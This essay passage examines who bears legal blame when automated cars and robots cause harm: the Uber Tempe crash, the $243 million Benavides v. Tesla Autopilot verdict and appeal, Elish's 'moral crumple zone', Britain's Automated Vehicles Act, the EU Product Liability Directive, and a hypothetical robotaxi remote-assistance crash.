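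The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of its drivers and a lack of measures against complacency. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing causes. These findings don't establish legal fault, and federal law bars their use as evidence in civil suits for damages.

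Uber settled with Herzberg's family within 11 days, on undisclosed terms (Vanian, 2018, *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident*). As a result, no civil jury divided the blame between Uber and Vasquez.

The county prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, so Sheila Polk, the prosecutor in a neighbouring county, reviewed the case. In a short letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but did not explain why. The original office then charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. According to NHPR, the prosecutor said that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", while her lawyer argued that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee.

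### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), it hit an SUV parked on the shoulder while Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was severely injured.

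Angulo and the estate of Benavides sued Tesla in federal court in Miami. WSHB, a law firm that defends companies, identifies two main questions at the trial in its analysis *Benavides v. Tesla*. One was whether Autopilot's design was defective because drivers could use it in unsafe conditions and it didn't monitor their attention well enough. The other was whether Tesla should be punished for marketing that suggested Autopilot could do more than it safely could. The judge had already dismissed a claim that this particular car had a manufacturing fault.

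Tesla blamed McGee, who had admitted responsibility, and argued that he had overridden the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs relied partly on crash data that Tesla had repeatedly denied having. They hired a forensic expert who recovered the data, which showed that Tesla had it all along, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*.

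In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee was not a defendant, and The Express Tribune (2025) notes that he will not pay his share of the award.

| Part of the award | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total compensation for the plaintiffs' losses | $129 million |
| McGee's 67%, which Tesla doesn't have to pay | About $86 million |
| Tesla's 33% | About $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | $200 million |
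| Total for Tesla to pay | About $243 million |

Punitive damages are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. To award them, the jury had to find gross negligence, which its instructions defined as conduct reckless enough to show conscious disregard for people's safety. The punitive award was about 0.02% of Tesla's value, which Hanson Bridgett (2025), another law firm, puts at about $1 trillion.

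After the verdict, Tesla asked for judgment in its favour, a new trial or an amended award. Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit.

Florida, Alabama and Georgia support Tesla's appeal. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that if the court upholds Tesla's liability, the states want it to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. That limit would be about $128 million if it were based on Tesla's own share of the compensatory damages. If it were based on the full $129 million, it would be $387 million and wouldn't reduce the award.

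Business groups also want the verdict reversed (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). The plaintiffs argue that the jury heard enough evidence that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

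The appeal was still pending on 9 November 2026, when Curley (2026) reported Tesla's argument that McGee's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the crash (*Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

### When blaming the supervisor helps the company

The Miami jury assigned the driver, McGee, twice as much blame as Tesla, but Tesla must still pay $243 million unless it wins its appeal. Blaming the driver cut Tesla's share of the compensation by about two-thirds, although Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) suggests that this strategy may not work with juries.

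The same strategy would have helped Uber much less in a civil trial. Vasquez was Uber's employee, so Uber would probably have had to pay for her negligence as well as its own. Tesla's customers aren't its employees, so Tesla has a stronger financial reason to argue that the supervisor was at fault.

An employer can pay damages for an employee, but the employee must serve any criminal sentence personally. Prosecutors charged Vasquez but not Uber. California prosecutors charged a driver with vehicular manslaughter after a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in 2019 and killed two people, NHPR reports. It is easier to prove that one driver looked away than that a company's many design and staffing decisions amounted to a crime.

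### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system often gets blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. Her 2019 paper "Moral Crumple Zones" compares this operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, the operator who takes the blame protects the technology and its makers instead.

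One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room went out as though the valve had closed. The light going out meant only that the system had sent the command to close it. Many accounts blamed the operators, who had made serious mistakes, but they were working from misleading instruments.

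One reply is that a driver who agrees to watch the road should be held liable if she doesn't. Other people can't choose whether to share the street with her, and the threat of prison will make some drivers watch more carefully. Vasquez had completed three weeks of training, knew about the phone ban and was paid to watch the road. McGee knew he had taken his eyes off the road.

This reply is convincing about a driver who chooses to look at a phone. It is much weaker about one who tries to watch the road but misses a hazard, because vigilance research shows that this happens even to motivated people. The NTSB described Vasquez's behaviour both as deliberate distraction and as a typical effect of complacency about automation. Both may be right. She could have put the phone away, but Uber should have expected that some of its drivers wouldn't.

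Elish's argument is most useful as a warning against ending an investigation once a careless supervisor has been found. By the time of the crash, Uber knew from its own checks that phone use was a problem among more than one of its safety drivers. Punishing Vasquez might make other safety drivers more careful, but Uber could have acted earlier by reviewing the video it already had, putting a second employee back in the car or leaving Volvo's emergency braking on.

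How much the supervisor could have done to prevent the harm also matters. An attentive driver in Tempe would probably have had time to prevent the crash, so some blame for Vasquez was fair. A remote agent would have had almost no chance to stop the Cruise car in San Francisco, so blaming the agent would clearly have made them a moral crumple zone.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain has tried to settle in advance who is responsible for a self-driving car. Under the Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if the car can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it so they can intervene immediately. The Act divides responsibility among three parties.

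- The *authorised self-driving entity*, usually the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how the car drives. Regulators can fine it, order it to make changes or suspend the car's authorisation.
- The *user-in-charge* is a person in the car who is in a position to take the controls. She is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself, for instance if it runs a red light.
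- A *licensed operator* oversees journeys that have no user-in-charge, such as driverless taxi rides, and has to deal with problems such as breakdowns.

The user-in-charge loses her immunity if she doesn't take control within the time allowed after a takeover request. The law may therefore punish someone who sleeps through a request, but not someone who was reading when the car made an error at a junction. The user-in-charge also remains responsible for matters such as insurance.

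The Act also makes it a crime for companies to withhold or falsify important safety information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. Senior managers can be personally liable. A developer that hid a known fault could face prosecution, which would make it harder to leave all the criminal blame with the person in the car.

Parliament created a separate route for compensation in 2018. If an authorised car causes a crash while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to prove that the software was defective.

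None of this would have given Vasquez or McGee immunity, because their cars needed someone to watch the road. In Britain, a person using a Level 2 system is still legally the driver. But the Act makes it an offence to market such a system in a way likely to confuse people into thinking the car can drive itself. The plaintiffs made a similar complaint about Autopilot.

The immunity depends on detailed regulations and an authorisation system that the government has been developing since 2024. It plans to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027. In June 2025 it announced that it would bring forward a permit scheme so that small commercial pilots of driverless taxis and bus-like services could start in spring 2026.

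### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive makes it easier to sue manufacturers. Member states have to put it into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products that companies place on the market after that date, so cars and robots already on sale generally remain under the 1985 rules.

The directive counts software as a product, whether it comes inside a machine or separately. A manufacturer can't defend itself by showing that a car was safe when it left the factory if a later update under its control made the car dangerous. It may also be liable for failing to supply an update that the car needed to stay safe.

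Someone injured by a machine rarely has access to its data or the expertise to interpret it. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protections for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The manufacturer doesn't disclose the evidence that the court ordered.
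- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm during reasonably foreseeable use.

A court can also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the injury, if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. The injured person still has to show that the presumed fact is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

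Unlike Florida law, the directive makes a manufacturer liable for a victim's full loss when a defect and another person's carelessness, such as a supervisor's, together cause the injury. The manufacturer can try to recover part of the loss from that person, but bears the risk that they can't pay. With the Miami jury's figures, Tesla would have owed the full $129 million in compensation instead of $42.6 million, although the directive doesn't provide for punitive damages. If the driver were the victim, a court could reduce her compensation because of her own carelessness.

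The directive is less useful to someone injured by a remote assistant's mistake. It covers digital services that a product needs in order to work, such as live traffic data for a navigation system. A court might extend this to a remote assistance centre, or it might decide that an employee's judgement isn't a digital service. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made negligence claims involving AI easier to prove, so these claims still depend on each country's law.

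### Robots at work

An American worker injured by a robot usually claims workers' compensation, which pays medical costs and part of her lost wages without requiring proof that anyone was at fault. In return, she generally can't sue her employer for negligence. She can still sue other companies, such as the robot's manufacturer or the integrator that assembled the robotic cell, and may recover much more, including money for pain and suffering.

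The first death caused by a robot led to a lawsuit. In 1979 a robot at a Ford casting plant in Michigan killed Robert Williams, who had climbed into a storage rack to retrieve parts. A jury later ordered the robot's manufacturer, part of Litton Industries, to pay his family $10 million.

Peter Hinterdobler, a technician, sued Tesla and the robot maker FANUC for $51 million over an injury at Tesla's factory in Fremont, California, in July 2023. He alleges that he was helping to take a FANUC robot apart when its arm suddenly swung free and knocked him unconscious. A court would have to establish whether the arm still held stored energy, who should have secured it and whether FANUC's design or instructions were inadequate. If Tesla was legally his employer, it can argue that workers' compensation is his only remedy against the company.

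This arrangement can make the robot's maker pay for mistakes that were largely the employer's. An employer that removes a guard to speed up production may owe only insurance benefits, while the maker faces a lawsuit because the robot could run without the guard. The maker can argue that the employer changed the machine. In many states, a jury can assign part of the fault to the employer even though the worker can't sue it.

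Remote operators complicate liability because an injured worker's remedy can depend on whether she and the operator have the same employer. If an operator at a robotics vendor restarts a picking robot while a warehouse worker is reaching into it, the worker could probably sue the vendor for its operator's negligence, because the vendor doesn't employ her. If the warehouse employed both of them, workers' compensation would usually be her only remedy against the warehouse.

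### A wrong answer, and the records that would settle the case

In this hypothetical case, a driverless taxi reaches roadworks where traffic in both directions shares one lane. A worker holds a sign with "stop" on one side and "slow" on the other. The ADS can't read the sign with confidence, so it sends a remote assistant a request to proceed. She approves it, and the car hits an oncoming motorcyclist and breaks his leg.

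| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | The car stops and sends the question with live video |
| 14:02:14 | The worker turns the sign from "slow" to "stop" |
| 14:02:17 | The assistant answers yes |
| 14:02:23 | The car moves off |
| 14:02:29 | The car's sensors detect the motorcycle |
| 14:02:32 | The car and the motorcycle collide |

The assistant's answer was wrong, but this alone doesn't show that she was careless. If a recording of her screen shows that the video had frozen with the sign still reading "slow", she answered sensibly, and the fault lies with the video connection or with software that accepted an answer based on an old picture. If the recording shows that the sign had clearly read "stop" for three seconds, she was probably negligent, and her employer would have to pay.

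The company's share of the blame could grow if her work records show that she had never trained on roadworks, was near the end of a long shift or had to answer within five seconds to meet a target. Each would suggest that the company had increased her risk of making a mistake.

The car's decision log would show how the car used the assistant's answer. The car waited six seconds before moving and may not have checked the sign again. If its own cameras could read "stop" by then but the software treated the assistant's answer as final, the motorcyclist could argue that the software's design was defective. The Austin school-bus case, in which a car accepted a wrong answer about the bus's signals, raises the same question.

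Sensor and braking data would show whether the car could still have reduced the harm. At 15 mph, with half a second to react and braking of 6 m/s², it would have stopped in about 1.6 seconds, and it had three seconds after detecting the motorcycle. If it didn't brake, the ADS also made a serious error, however bad the advice was. Stopping might not have prevented the collision in a narrow lane, but the motorcyclist would have hit a stationary car instead of one driving towards him.

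The roadworks company may be responsible too. If its worker at the other end had also turned a sign to "slow", both vehicles had reason to enter the lane. Radio messages between the two workers, or video from other cars, could show whether the second sign was turned.

The motorcyclist could sue the assistant personally, but she probably couldn't pay much, so he would normally sue the company. If a separate staffing firm employed her, the robotaxi company might deny responsibility for her mistake. A court would then look at who trained her, set her targets and supervised her work. Germany reduces this problem by requiring the keeper of a driverless vehicle to insure the technical supervisor's liability as well.

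A prosecutor would be unlikely to charge the assistant for an honest mistake. But if the records showed she had been watching a television show, her legal position would be much closer to Vasquez's.

Almost all of this evidence would belong to the company, which may not keep all of it for long. Even a forensic expert like the one in the Miami case may be unable to recover a recording of an assistant's screen once the company has deleted it. Regulators could require companies to save the question, the picture on the assistant's screen, her answer and the car's response for every request in the minute before a crash, all timed by synchronised clocks.
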